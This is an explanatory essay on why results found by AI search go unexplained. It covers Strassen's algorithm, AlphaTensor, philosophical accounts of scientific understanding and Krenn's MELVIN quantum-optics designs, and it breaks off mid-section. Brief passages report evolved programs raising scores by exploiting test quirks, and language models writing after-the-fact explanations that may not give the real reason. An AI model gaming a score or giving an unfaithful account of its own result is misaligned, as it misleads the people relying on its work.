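# Understanding scientific results that AI finds but does not explain

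## What a search algorithm returns and what it leaves out

A search algorithm solves a problem by proposing candidate answers, scoring each one, keeping the better ones and repeating. Engineers and mathematicians have used such algorithms for decades. Searches that use machine learning now design physics experiments, beat the best human players at Go, and find mathematical constructions and proofs that specialists had missed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who worked with them. In one, an algorithm proposed quantum optics experiments that looked impossible.

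A search algorithm returns an answer, such as a layout of optical parts or a table of numbers, often without an explanation. People can sometimes confirm in minutes that the answer works and then need decades to find out why.

### The parts of a search

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The goal is to find a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The search starts with a random graph and adds or removes one edge at a time. A graph's score is its number of edges minus a penalty for each triangle or four-cycle. If a change raises the score, the search keeps it; otherwise, it goes back to the previous graph. It stops when no single change raises the score.

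The score is the *objective* of the search, and the graph left at the end is its *solution*. Other searches have the same parts but may generate new candidates by making random changes, following a gradient, using a tree search that looks several moves ahead, or having a language model edit code, as Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do. Some searches keep one candidate at a time, and others keep a population. They stop when nothing improves any more or when time runs out, so a better candidate may still exist.

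A person has to write the objective, and this can be the hard part. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a run for their mathematical problems. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. The search ignores anything that people leave out of the objective. Dharna and colleagues write that machine-learning methods often "give you what you asked for but not what you wanted".

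People want explanations but rarely ask for them. In the graph problem, the algorithm keeps an edge because the score went up. It never works out what that edge does for the graph as a whole.

There are three things to know about a solution, and they are easy to confuse. The first is that it works, which is verified by counting edges and looking for triangles. The second is its history, or how the search found it: the starting graph, the changes made and the stopping point. The third is why it works, meaning the general *principle* that makes this arrangement good and would also yield good arrangements in other cases. The best graph on 50 points, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, happens to have a short and elegant description, but a hill-climb that landed on it would return only a list of edges and a score.

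### Strassen's seven multiplications

A famous piece of algebra, found by hand, shows how far apart the three can be. To multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B the ordinary way, one computes four entries, each the sum of two products. The top left entry, for instance, is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. That makes eight multiplications. In 1968 the mathematician Volker Strassen set out to prove that nobody could do better, as *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* (2016) recounts, and found a way to do it with seven:

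- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The four entries of the product are then c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ and c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆.

A large matrix can be cut into four blocks, and the same formulas hold with blocks in place of numbers. Each product of blocks then splits again in the same way, so the saving of one multiplication in eight compounds. The number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices falls from about n³ to about n^2.807.

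Checking the scheme takes only patience. For the top left entry, expand the four products:

- m₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
- m₄ = a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
- −m₅ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
- m₇ = a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, leaving a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, which is correct. The other three entries also come out correct when expanded in the same way, which proves that the scheme works.

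Expanding the products confirms that Strassen's algorithm works but doesn't explain why it exists. Nor does it show whether six products might be enough, whether 3×3 matrices allow a similar saving, or what led to a factor like a₁₁ + a₂₂. Grochow and Moore (2017), in *Designing Strassen's Algorithm*, write that the verification "gives no sense of why such a decomposition exists". Strassen found the algorithm by elimination while trying to prove it impossible, which explains how he found it but not why it exists.

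Grochow and Moore give a reason that starts from an equilateral triangle. The three vectors of length one from its centre to its corners, w₁, w₂ and w₃, add up to zero. They also point evenly in all directions, meaning that the average of the three matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ is half the identity matrix. This second property lets one write 2×2 matrix multiplication as a sum over all ordered triples of corners (i, j, k), repeats allowed. The sum has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 terms, each needing one multiplication, which is far more than the usual eight.

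Each term has three factors, which pair corner i with j, j with k, and k with i. We now replace the second vector in these factors with the differences wⱼ − wᵢ, wₖ − wⱼ, and wᵢ − wₖ, respectively. If any two of the three corners coincide, one of these differences is zero, so the whole term is zero. This leaves only the triples with three different corners, and there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of them.

The change must alter the total, but only by a single correction term. Multiplying out the differences produces mixed terms, each of which contains some corner exactly once. Because the three vectors add up to zero, summing over that corner gives zero. The remaining correction is (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), the first product in Strassen's own list. It takes one multiplication, which brings the count from six to seven.

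Unlike the expansion, this derivation shows where the number seven comes from and extends to matrices of other sizes. In n dimensions the triangle becomes a simplex with n + 1 corners, and the same argument gives n³ − n + 1 multiplications. For 3×3 matrices that is 25, where the ordinary method needs 27. The derivation also accounts for Strassen's scheme in particular, because the mathematician Hans de Groote proved in 1978 that all seven-product schemes are the same scheme in different coordinates.

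The triangle argument does not lead to the best schemes for larger matrices. Julian Laderman's 3×3 scheme from 1976 uses 23 multiplications, fewer than the argument gives. A separate proof is needed to show that six products are too few for 2×2 matrices. The argument also produces coefficients that involve √3 and fractions, while Strassen's are all 0, 1 or −1 and so work in any number system where one can add, subtract and multiply. Grochow and Moore left open whether an equally clear argument could account for that. Their argument appeared 48 years after Strassen's paper. In their view, several earlier attempts had relied on ad hoc steps or on calculations that taught the reader little.

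### The same problem, given to a machine

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for such schemes into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional table of numbers (a tensor) that records which entry of A times which entry of B belongs in which entry of the product. Each move picks one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the table. When the table is all zeros, the moves so far form a correct scheme. The player loses one point per move, and loses more if the game reaches the step limit with numbers still on the board, depending on how much work seems to remain. Their system, AlphaTensor, uses a neural network to suggest moves and a tree search to look ahead. There are usually more than a trillion possible moves at each step.

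AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's scheme and found schemes for larger matrices. For 4×4 matrices, using Strassen's method twice takes 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a scheme that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers the record is now 48, according to the University of Lille's online catalogue entry *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*. AlphaEvolve found the original 48-multiplication scheme in 2025 using complex numbers, and *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a version without them.

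(For very large matrices these small schemes no longer give the best known rate. Applied over and over, the 48-product scheme costs about n^2.79. In November 2026 OpenAI released a preprint arguing that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4; the machine-checked proof that came with it is partial, as Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports. A human mathematician had by then already written up the 9/4 method for other people to read: Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.)

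AlphaTensor's game scores schemes only by how many multiplications they use. For 2×2 matrices, this singles out one scheme, but for 3×3 matrices many schemes tie. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026) presents 62,029 schemes with 23 multiplications, no two of which are the same scheme in different coordinates. They differ in how many additions they need. Laderman's scheme takes 98 as he wrote it and 62 after rearrangement, while others take 55. A search that stops at the first 23-multiplication scheme it finds will return one of many, and there is no reason to expect it to be the one a person would find easiest to read.

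People sometimes add simplicity to the objective, for instance by counting additions or non-zero coefficients. This helps, but a short scheme can still leave out the reason it works, as Strassen's does.

Better checking does not explain a result either. Sidebottom (2026), in *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*, verified a 3×3 scheme in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He also proved, by ruling out every alternative, that no equivalent scheme can use fewer than 51 additions under his way of counting. The proof establishes the minimum but does not explain why it is 51.

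A plain search discards failed candidates, even though they might show which features matter. AlphaTensor does learn from its finished games, good and bad, but what it learns is stored in the network's weights, where nobody can look it up.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, kept the full history of 121 runs in which language models rewrote programs to raise a score. They stored 10,672 different programs, along with the prompts, scores and parentage of each. The line from the starting program to the winning program was typically four to six steps long, and most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the result. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

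Even a complete log did not show why a score rose. A score can rise because the program contains a new idea, uses better constants in an old one, or exploits quirks of the test. On one competitive programming problem, two systems both improved their public scores, but on hidden tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610. To tell such cases apart, Pelleriti and colleagues had to experiment by rerunning a step, retuning the constants, or removing a component and checking the score. The log was still useful for deciding where to experiment.

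### What different kinds of solution show

How much work remains depends heavily on the form of the solution. The list below ranks the forms by how much a reader can usually learn from them, starting with the most.

| Form of the solution | What a reader can see | What the reader must still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Which quantities matter, and how the result changes with each | Why these quantities and no others |
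| Program | The steps, and what they do on other inputs | Which steps matter, if the code is long |
| Diagram | The parts and their connections | What each part contributes |
| Formal proof | That every step follows from earlier ones | Which few steps carry the idea |
| Raw parameters | The values | What any of them is for |
| Trained network | Its answer to one question at a time | The rule behind the answers |

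The order is a judgement about typical cases, and size can change it. Strassen's scheme has only a handful of parameters, so people can at least read it. The 48-product scheme for 4×4 matrices is harder to read. In *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) started from a version made up of three tables with 1,072 non-zero numbers in total. They found an equivalent version with 624, which needs less computation but is about as opaque.

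Programs rank high because simple ones tend to describe orderly objects, while a messy graph where a hill-climbing search got stuck may have no short program that describes it. This applies to programs that build the solution directly, but Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that search for one. They report that these search programs are hard to interpret, even when people can study the object the program finds.

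Formal proofs rank low, which may surprise readers who expect a proof to give reasons. Some contain an idea that the reader has to work to find, but a formal proof that a matrix scheme is correct may just be the expansion of c₁₁ above with many more terms.

Language models can write an explanation to go with a result. *A 55-Addition Rank-23 Scheme for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication via Exact Two-Sided Minimization* (2026) came out of a long collaboration with Anthropic's Claude, which built the search tools, wrote the Lean proof and drafted much of the paper under the author's direction. The author doesn't ask readers to take the result on trust, because anyone can rerun the checks to confirm that the scheme works. Those checks don't cover an explanation of why it works. A model may have written that explanation after the fact, and it may or may not give the real reason, so it is a hypothesis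 that somebody has to test.

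## What it means to understand a result, and how to tell

To check whether an explanation is good, we need some idea of what a good one lets people do. Carl Hempel, who did foundational work on scientific explanation, thought philosophers could ignore understanding because it was subjective and only a psychological by-product of research. The physicist Lord Kelvin thought the test of understanding something in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it, while Erwin Schrödinger wanted to be able to visualise it.

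The question became practical for the physicist Mario Krenn, whose programs design quantum optics experiments. A design that beats every human one must contain some trick worth learning, but finding the trick usually took his group weeks. Krenn and Champion (2026) recall in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that around 2019 the group began to think about how AI could help people understand more, and realised they couldn't say what understanding was. The group found a usable definition in the work of the philosopher Henk de Regt.

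### De Regt and Dieks's account

De Regt and Dennis Dieks published their account in 2005, and de Regt developed it in a 2017 book. It consists of two criteria. Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory T is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if "they can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". That is the book's wording, as quoted by Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. (De Regt is one of the colleagues.)

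Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century explanation of a gas under a piston is a good example. He pictured air as tiny spheres that fly in all directions and hold the piston up by constantly hitting it. Visionlearning's *Physical States and Properties* retells his argument that when the air is heated, the spheres fly faster, hit the piston more often and push it higher. A reader who follows this can see what heating will do without calculating anything.

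A molecule of mass m, bouncing at speed v between two walls a distance L apart, hits a given wall once every 2L/v seconds and gives it a push of 2mv each time. The average force is therefore mv²/L. Adding up N molecules moving in all three dimensions gives a pressure of Nmv²/(3V), where V is the volume of the box and v² is now an average. Someone could use this formula for years and get every pressure right without picturing the gas as moving molecules. With that picture, they could also see that the speed is squared because a faster molecule hits the wall both more often and harder.

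De Regt makes the same point with an imaginary oracle that predicts everything correctly. It would be "nothing but a black box that produces seemingly arbitrary predictions" (quoted in Findl and Suárez, 2021, *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*), and scientists would want to open it. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in this class. They also imagine a search that finds the best battery material ever made. The material could transform the industry, but finding it would add no understanding if chemists could not use the principle behind it elsewhere without computation.

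Meeting the intelligibility criterion is sufficient for a theory to be intelligible, but not necessary. The criterion suits mathematical theories such as those of physics, and other kinds of theory may be intelligible in other ways.

Whether a theory is intelligible also depends on who is using it. De Regt defines intelligibility as the value scientists attach to the qualities that make a theory easier to use. These qualities can include simplicity, a causal mechanism or a picture, but they help only people with the skill to use them. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt examined nearly three centuries of physics and showed that no one set of qualities had worked throughout. On this view, Kelvin's models and Schrödinger's pictures were tools for understanding, not understanding itself. Similarly, the triangle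 argument for Strassen's seven multiplications makes the number seven clear only to readers who are comfortable with vectors.

A theory may also be intelligible in one representation but not in another. Krenn's group built on this idea in Theseus, a program that returns its quantum optics designs as pared-down graphs.

The criteria mention scientists, but they require an ability, which can be observed in anything that has it. Barman and colleagues therefore want to judge machines as teachers judge students, by their answers rather than their internal processes. In their view, the fact that a language model works by predicting the next word does not settle whether it understands.

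Everything a program does is a calculation, so it is hard to say when a program has recognised a consequence "without performing exact calculations". Krenn and Champion admit that this makes the account difficult to apply directly to AI. Barman and colleagues avoid the problem by grading answers to questions. Some questions ask for facts, such as the charge of the electron. Others ask why something happens, or what would happen if things were different, such as how the period of a weight on a spring would change if the spring were stiffer, or what would happen if the spring broke. The more of these questions an agent answers correctly, the more it understands. This test allows calculation, so a program that simulated the spring afresh each time would do well on the what-if questions, and the test relies on the why-questions to reveal what the program doesn't understand.

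### Truth, ability and skill

Many philosophers find de Regt's account too lenient because it doesn't require the explanation to be true. According to *Technological Understanding*, the typical view is that a scientist understands a phenomenon when they can access an adequate explanation of it, usually a true one. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding is just knowing a correct explanation.

De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, replies that the crucial condition is intelligibility, since scientists gain understanding from idealised and even fictional models. Bernoulli's spheres are an example, because air consists mostly of two-atom molecules, which are not spheres and attract one another slightly. Barman and colleagues argue that if only true theories gave understanding, much of past and present science would have given none. Someone who thinks understanding requires truth can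 answer that Bernoulli was right about what mattered, which is that moving particles cause the pressure.

A standard this lenient can admit bad explanations, though. The reviewer of de Regt's book objects that a just-so story, made up to fit the facts, could be coherent, agree with the evidence and still pass. De Regt also accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of the flagpole that casts it. One can calculate the height from the shadow, but most people would say that the height explains the shadow. These objections matter when a language model writes the explanation for its own result, because it can produce a fluent story that fits the one known case on demand.

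Other philosophers care less about explanations and more about what people can do. For Stephen Grimm, understanding something means being able to anticipate how changing one part of it will change another. Findl and Suárez go further and argue that people can understand something without any explanation. Their example is an early COVID-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which fitted curves to reported data and contained nothing about how the virus spread. Epidemiologists gradually learned which variables drove the death rate by comparing the model's forecasts with what happened and correcting the model. Findl and Suárez call this descriptive understanding. De Regt would say that such a model has descriptive and perhaps predictive value but doesn't provide explanatory understanding. The disagreement may be partly about what to call "understanding", since both sides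 agree on what the epidemiologists could do and that they lacked an explanation.

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart argues that understanding requires skill rather than just ability. Good eyesight is an ability, but people who have it don't understand more than people who don't. A radiologist who can spot a tumour in an X-ray has a skill, which she worked to acquire and uses deliberately. She may have it before she can explain her method. In Stuart's view, people have pragmatic understanding when they have skills that help them achieve some aim and are responsible for having those skills. Success by luck or instinct doesn't count. He concludes that no current or near-future algorithm has this kind of understanding, though people can use algorithms to build their own skills.

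### Opaque models and opaque results

Boge points out in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that people who complain that AI is a black box may mean that they don't know how the model works inside, or that they don't know how to make sense of its output.

An opaque method and an unexplained result can each occur without the other. AlphaTensor's network is opaque, but when it rediscovered Strassen's scheme, Grochow and Moore could already explain the result. Anyone can follow every step of the hill-climbing search for graphs, but the graph on which it gets stuck may still make no sense to anyone.

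Boge argues that scientists explain a model in order to understand the phenomenon, and he sketches three ways to reach that understanding. Scientists can work out how the model makes its predictions and adopt the method themselves. They can build a separate, explanatory model that matches its predictions. Or they can use machine learning to discover facts and dependencies directly, without explaining the model at all. Krenn and Champion doubt that looking inside the machine is the best option. They point out that people learn what a colleague knows by talking to the colleague, without examining any neural circuits.

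### A design that nobody can explain

Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design gravitational wave detectors, instruments that hundreds of researchers had been improving for two or three decades. The search found more than a dozen designs that are more sensitive, at least in theory. The team could calculate that the designs work, but after half a year of analysis they still could not see the idea behind them.

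Suppose a laboratory builds one of these detectors, and its engineers learn to tune it, repair it and notice when it drifts. Stuart could credit them with pragmatic understanding. De Regt could not yet say they understand the design, because they have no explanation of why this layout beats the old ones, even though they know the optics and can foresee what a mirror will do in simpler instruments. A theory can be intelligible for a simple device but not for a complicated one.

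Suppose someone proposes an elegant explanation for the extra sensitivity. It fits all the measurements, and physicists use it to sketch further designs that work. Years later, the explanation turns out to be false. Khalifa would have to say that the physicists never understood the detector, while de Regt could say that they did, to some degree.

A language model might also answer every question about the detector when no person can. Barman and colleagues would then have good grounds to say that the model understands it, but Stuart would not. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) would not consider the machine's understanding enough, because they hold in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that science aims at understanding that people share and pass on. They call a finding "verified" once somebody has checked it by accepted methods, and "understood" only when members of the scientific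 community can also explain, defend and contest it. No single member has to grasp the whole explanation, as long as the members do collectively. They want every paper that reports an AI-found result to state whether any human can explain why it holds.

The label would be useful whichever philosopher is right, but it would have to be based on something more reliable than the authors' feeling that they understand the result.

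### Microscope, muse and agent

Krenn and colleagues asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them reach new ideas. They sorted the answers and cases from the literature into roles that a machine can play.

A computer can be a "computational microscope", letting people see what no experiment can yet show. For instance, simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein revealed new functions of the sugars attached to it, which differ between the protein's open and closed shapes. This changed how biologists think about such sugars in general.

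A computer can also be a source of inspiration. In one search for the crystal structure of ammonia under high pressure, researchers expected densely packed NH₃ molecules, but the most stable arrangement had alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionization, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry. Chemists have since generalised it into a principle that people can apply to matter under pressure without running a simulation.

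In the remaining role, the "agent of understanding", the machine would do both. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues found no example of such a machine. They did not count the programs that had rediscovered known laws of physics, because the programmers knew what they were looking for and might have built in hints without meaning to.

Under one proposal, a machine understands a theory if it can either recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context, or transfer its understanding to a human expert. In a test based on these conditions, a teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory and its consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and student separately, in various contexts. If the referee can't distinguish their explanations by quality, the teacher counts as having scientific understanding.

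Barman and colleagues found several faults in this test. A good teacher fails if the student is a poor learner. If teacher and student are equally wrong, the referee can't tell them apart and the teacher passes. A different referee, asking about different contexts, might reach a different verdict. Barman and colleagues propose to test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material, and to use the student's gain to measure the teaching. They would test the teacher separately to measure the teacher's own understanding.

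Each run of either version takes a human student, a human referee and time to teach. Krenn and Champion, returning to the original test in 2026, concede that it "cannot be scaled". The before-and-after version also needs a new student each time it is repeated on the same idea, because nobody can learn an idea for the first time twice. A search that scores thousands of candidates can't include a lesson on each, which is one reason why understanding is missing from the objective. Krenn and Champion ask whether a computer could calculate some approximation, and so maximise it, but they leave the question open.

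### Five tests to try on a result

A person can still learn a good deal about one result in an afternoon. The accounts disagree about what understanding is, but they suggest much the same tests for it. Here are five, each applied to the gas in a box. Passing them doesn't prove that an explanation is true, but each test is another chance to catch a false one.

1. Predict the effect of a change. Push in one end of the box until it is half as long, and keep the temperature the same. What happens to the pressure on the side walls? The molecules hit them as often and as hard as before, but on half the area, so the pressure doubles. At the ends the area is the same, and the molecules have half as far to travel between hits, so the pressure doubles there too. This is de Regt and Dieks's intelligibility criterion almost as it stands. The prediction has to come before anyone runs the numbers, or the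 oracle would pass as well.

2. Solve a new case by hand, preferably one that the explanation was not written for. Fill the box with equal numbers of helium atoms and nitrogen molecules, and make a tiny hole in the side. At a given temperature both have the same average energy of motion, ½mv². A nitrogen molecule is seven times as heavy as a helium atom, so the helium moves about √7, or 2.6, times as fast and at first escapes that much faster. The formula for the pressure doesn't mention leaks. Someone who had only memorised it would be stuck, as Krenn and colleagues' battery chemists would be with any material except the one they were given.

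3. Say which parts matter. The pressure depends on how many molecules there are, how much energy they have and how much room. It doesn't depend on the shape of the box. It doesn't depend on the kind of gas either, because heavier molecules at the same temperature move more slowly and the two effects cancel. Barman and colleagues recommend questions of the form "why this rather than that?", which help here because a person can't answer them by listing everything. With a machine-found design, one can often check the answer by taking the part out.

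4. Say where the solution will fail. The textbook chapter *Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws* assumes that the molecules are small compared with the gaps between them and that they ignore one another. Both assumptions break down if someone squeezes the gas hard enough. A person who understands the explanation can also say which way the error will go: attraction between the molecules lowers the pressure, and the space that they take up raises it. Just-so stories tend to do badly on this test, because a story made to fit one case rarely comes with limits.

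5. Teach someone else, and check with new questions. Ask a student why a sealed plastic bottle swells in the sun, then explain about the molecules. Afterwards, ask why a bottle that a hiker empties and closes on a mountain top crumples on the way down. A student who has learned only that heat raises pressure will not get far. One who has the picture can say that the bottle holds thin mountain air, so that in the valley more molecules hit it from outside than from inside. If the student fails, the fault may lie with the student, the teacher or the explanation, so it is worth trying more than one student.

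## Working out the principle from a single solution

A search often returns just one solution, which fits many principles. Strassen's scheme multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven products. Someone who knew only that number might guess that the scheme extends to n×n matrices with n³ − 1, n³ − n + 1, or n² + n + 1 products, because all three formulas give 7 when n is 2. For 3×3 matrices they give 26, 25 and 13.

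Another data point rules out some formulas but doesn't settle which one is right. When n is 1, the matrices are just numbers, and multiplying them takes one product. That rules out n³ − 1, which gives 0, and n² + n + 1, which gives 3. But 6n − 5 still fits, since it gives 1 when n is 1 and 7 when n is 2, and it gives 13 for 3×3 matrices. Grochow and Moore could choose n³ − n + 1 because they had an argument that produced it.

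People with only one solution can still look for clues outside it. They can ask what theory led them to expect, compare the solution with others from the same search, look for something similar in older work, or run the search again under tighter rules. Mario Krenn's group did all four when his program MELVIN returned a design he thought was impossible.

### Ten dimensions from two crystals

In Krenn's experiments a laser shines on a special crystal, which occasionally emits a pair of photons. The two photons can be entangled, meaning that they share one joint state, so that measuring one of them settles what a measurement of the other will show. The dimension of the entanglement is the number of alternatives in that joint state. In an account that he gave to Dharna and colleagues, Krenn explains it with colours. In two-dimensional entanglement, both photons are red or both are green. In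 three-dimensional entanglement, both may also be blue. (MELVIN's designs mostly used orbital angular momentum, roughly the amount of twist in the light wave, in place of colour.)

With three or more photons, each one can be entangled with the rest in a different number of dimensions. For example, in a superposition where three photons have the values 000, 101, 210 or 311, the first photon has four possible values and the others have two each, so physicists label the state (4,2,2).

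According to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, Krenn and his colleagues spent weeks at blackboards in late 2013 trying to design an experiment that would put three photons into a superposition of 000, 111 and 222. They failed, so Krenn wrote a program called MELVIN. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. MELVIN starts with two crystals, adds beam splitters, holograms and other standard parts at random, and calculates what the photons will do. It reports the designs whose output meets the criteria. There are about 10¹⁵ possible arrangements. In about 150 hours on a notebook computer, MELVIN found 51 designs, including one for the state the group had been trying to produce.

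Krenn had given the program two crystals, each able to make a pair with three-dimensional entanglement. Three alternatives for each pair make 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so he assumed that no arrangement could exceed nine dimensions. After about 50,000 hours of processor time, the program had produced 21 kinds of entanglement, only one of which exceeded this limit, with ten dimensions (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020, *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*). Krenn first thought, "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist".

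The outlier turned up because the group's objective allowed any new kind of entanglement rather than specifying a target state. The twenty ordinary results made the outlier easy to notice.

### The assumption behind the limit

Krenn's limit holds if each crystal makes one pair of photons. But sometimes one crystal makes two pairs and the other makes none, which also gives four photons. The group already knew about these double emissions and had seen MELVIN's designs exclude them. In 50 of the 51 designs from 2015, one of the four paths from the crystals never mixes with any other. Krenn and colleagues worked out that this removes double emissions from the data, since only events with a photon in all four detectors count.

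In the ten-dimensional design, double emissions added alternatives that the 3 × 3 calculation leaves out. Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues explain in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016) that the photons could come from both crystals, all from crystal 1 or all from crystal 2. Nothing in the apparatus could reveal which had happened, so the three possibilities formed a superposition.

The group's first explanation was narrower. Describing a ten-dimensional design, also in its 2015 paper, the group wrote that going above six dimensions requires a hologram, which shifts the twist of some photons before they combine with others. This explanation covers the parts of the design, so someone who had only this to go on would try adding holograms and might never ask which crystal had produced the photons.

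The group changed the rules and searched again to separate the general idea from the details of one design. This time the program could use several crystals with overlapping paths, but no beam splitters or other ways of making photons interact. It still found a way to produce high-dimensional entanglement, so beam splitters were not essential. The group then allowed only polarisation, which has two alternatives, horizontal and vertical. The program again found a solution, and this one was simple enough for the group to see the idea.

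A related idea was already more than twenty years old. In 1991 Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel, following a suggestion by Zhe-Yu Ou, set up two crystals that together emitted one pair of photons, either into paths a and b or into paths c and d. They lined up path b with path d, so that nothing could show which crystal a photon arriving there had come from. Its partner was therefore in a superposition of paths a and c. In symbols, (|a⟩|b⟩ + |c⟩|d⟩)/√2 becomes (|a⟩ + |c⟩)|d⟩/√2.

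Krenn had not heard of this experiment, and the technique was not in MELVIN's toolbox. Krenn's supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, had worked on a similar experiment in 1994, in which both photons' paths overlap. Two crystals that would each emit 1,000 pairs a second can then together emit 4,000 pairs a second or none, depending on a slight change in the length of one path. But researchers had not explored the idea as a general way to make entanglement. *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity* (2021), a review of Mandel's experiment and the work that followed, is subtitled "The awakening of a sleeping beauty".

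Once they understood the idea, Krenn and his colleagues could design experiments by hand. One of the simplest uses four crystals and four paths. None of the crystals makes entangled photons.

| Crystal | Paths of its two photons | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c | horizontal |
| 2 | b and d | horizontal |
| 3 | c and d | vertical |
| 4 | a and b | vertical |

The laser is weak, so events with more than two pairs are rare enough to ignore. Detectors in all four paths can click together only if crystals 1 and 2 both fire or crystals 3 and 4 both fire, because no other combination puts one photon in every path. Crystals 1 and 3, for example, put two photons in c and none in b. Since nothing shows which two crystals fired, the four photons are in a superposition of all horizontal and all vertical. They are entangled although every pair started out unentangled. The group called the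 method entanglement by path identity.

### From four numbers to graphs

Two more crystals, for the paths a–d and b–c, add a third alternative and make the entanglement three-dimensional. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that the group then counted the ways to combine more sources of photon pairs. For one, two, three and four sources, the counts were 1, 1, 6 and 6240. The group looked these numbers up in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and found that they appear in graph theory.

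The experiments are like a tournament in which each path is a player, each crystal is a game, and each round is a set of crystals that puts one photon in every path. Eight players can all play one another once in seven rounds of four games. There are 6,240 ways to divide these games into rounds, if the order of the rounds doesn't matter. For six players there are 6 ways, and for four or two players there is only one.

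Four numbers aren't much evidence, as the formulas for Strassen's seven show. But few simple rules give 6240 after 1, 1 and 6, so the match was worth pursuing. Krenn, Gu and Zeilinger (2017) confirmed the connection directly in *Quantum Experiments and Graphs*. In these graphs, each path is a point and each crystal is a line between two points. A set of lines that touches every point exactly once, called a perfect matching, corresponds to one term of the final superposition.

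With the graphs, the group found a mistake in its own first paper. In 2016 it had written that adding crystals would extend the four-photon design to larger numbers of photons, with more dimensions as well. Consider six photons in paths a to f, with three layers of three crystals:

- layer 0: a–b, c–d, e–f
- layer 1: a–c, b–e, d–f
- layer 2: b–d, a–e, c–f

Each layer puts one photon in every path, which gives the three intended terms, 000000, 111111 and 222222. But crystals e–f from layer 0, a–c from layer 1 and b–d from layer 2 together also put one photon in every path, which adds an unintended fourth term, 121200. With five layers there are 15 terms, and only five of them are intended.

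The problem does not arise with four photons, because only two crystals fire, and any two crystals from different layers share a path. Krenn, Gu and Zeilinger proved that the four-photon case, from which the group had generalised, is the only exception. With more than four photons, setups of this kind produce the clean state in two dimensions but never in three or more.

The group also found that joining two four-photon setups with an extra measurement gets around the problem. Mathematicians are still studying a harder version of the question, in which unwanted terms may cancel one another. *Connectivity Bounds for GHZ Graphs* (2026) is a recent contribution.

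*Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) describes a laboratory test of the idea. A team led by Lan-Tian Feng later tested a four-crystal design on a single chip, collecting data for more than 16 hours. In that design, interference can make either all four detectors click together or none of them click.

### Entangling particles with no shared past

A few years later, Krenn again doubted a design that a machine had produced. In 1993 Zeilinger and his colleagues had proposed entanglement swapping, a way to entangle particles that never meet. It starts with two entangled pairs, A with B and C with D. A joint measurement on B and C destroys them and leaves A and D entangled.

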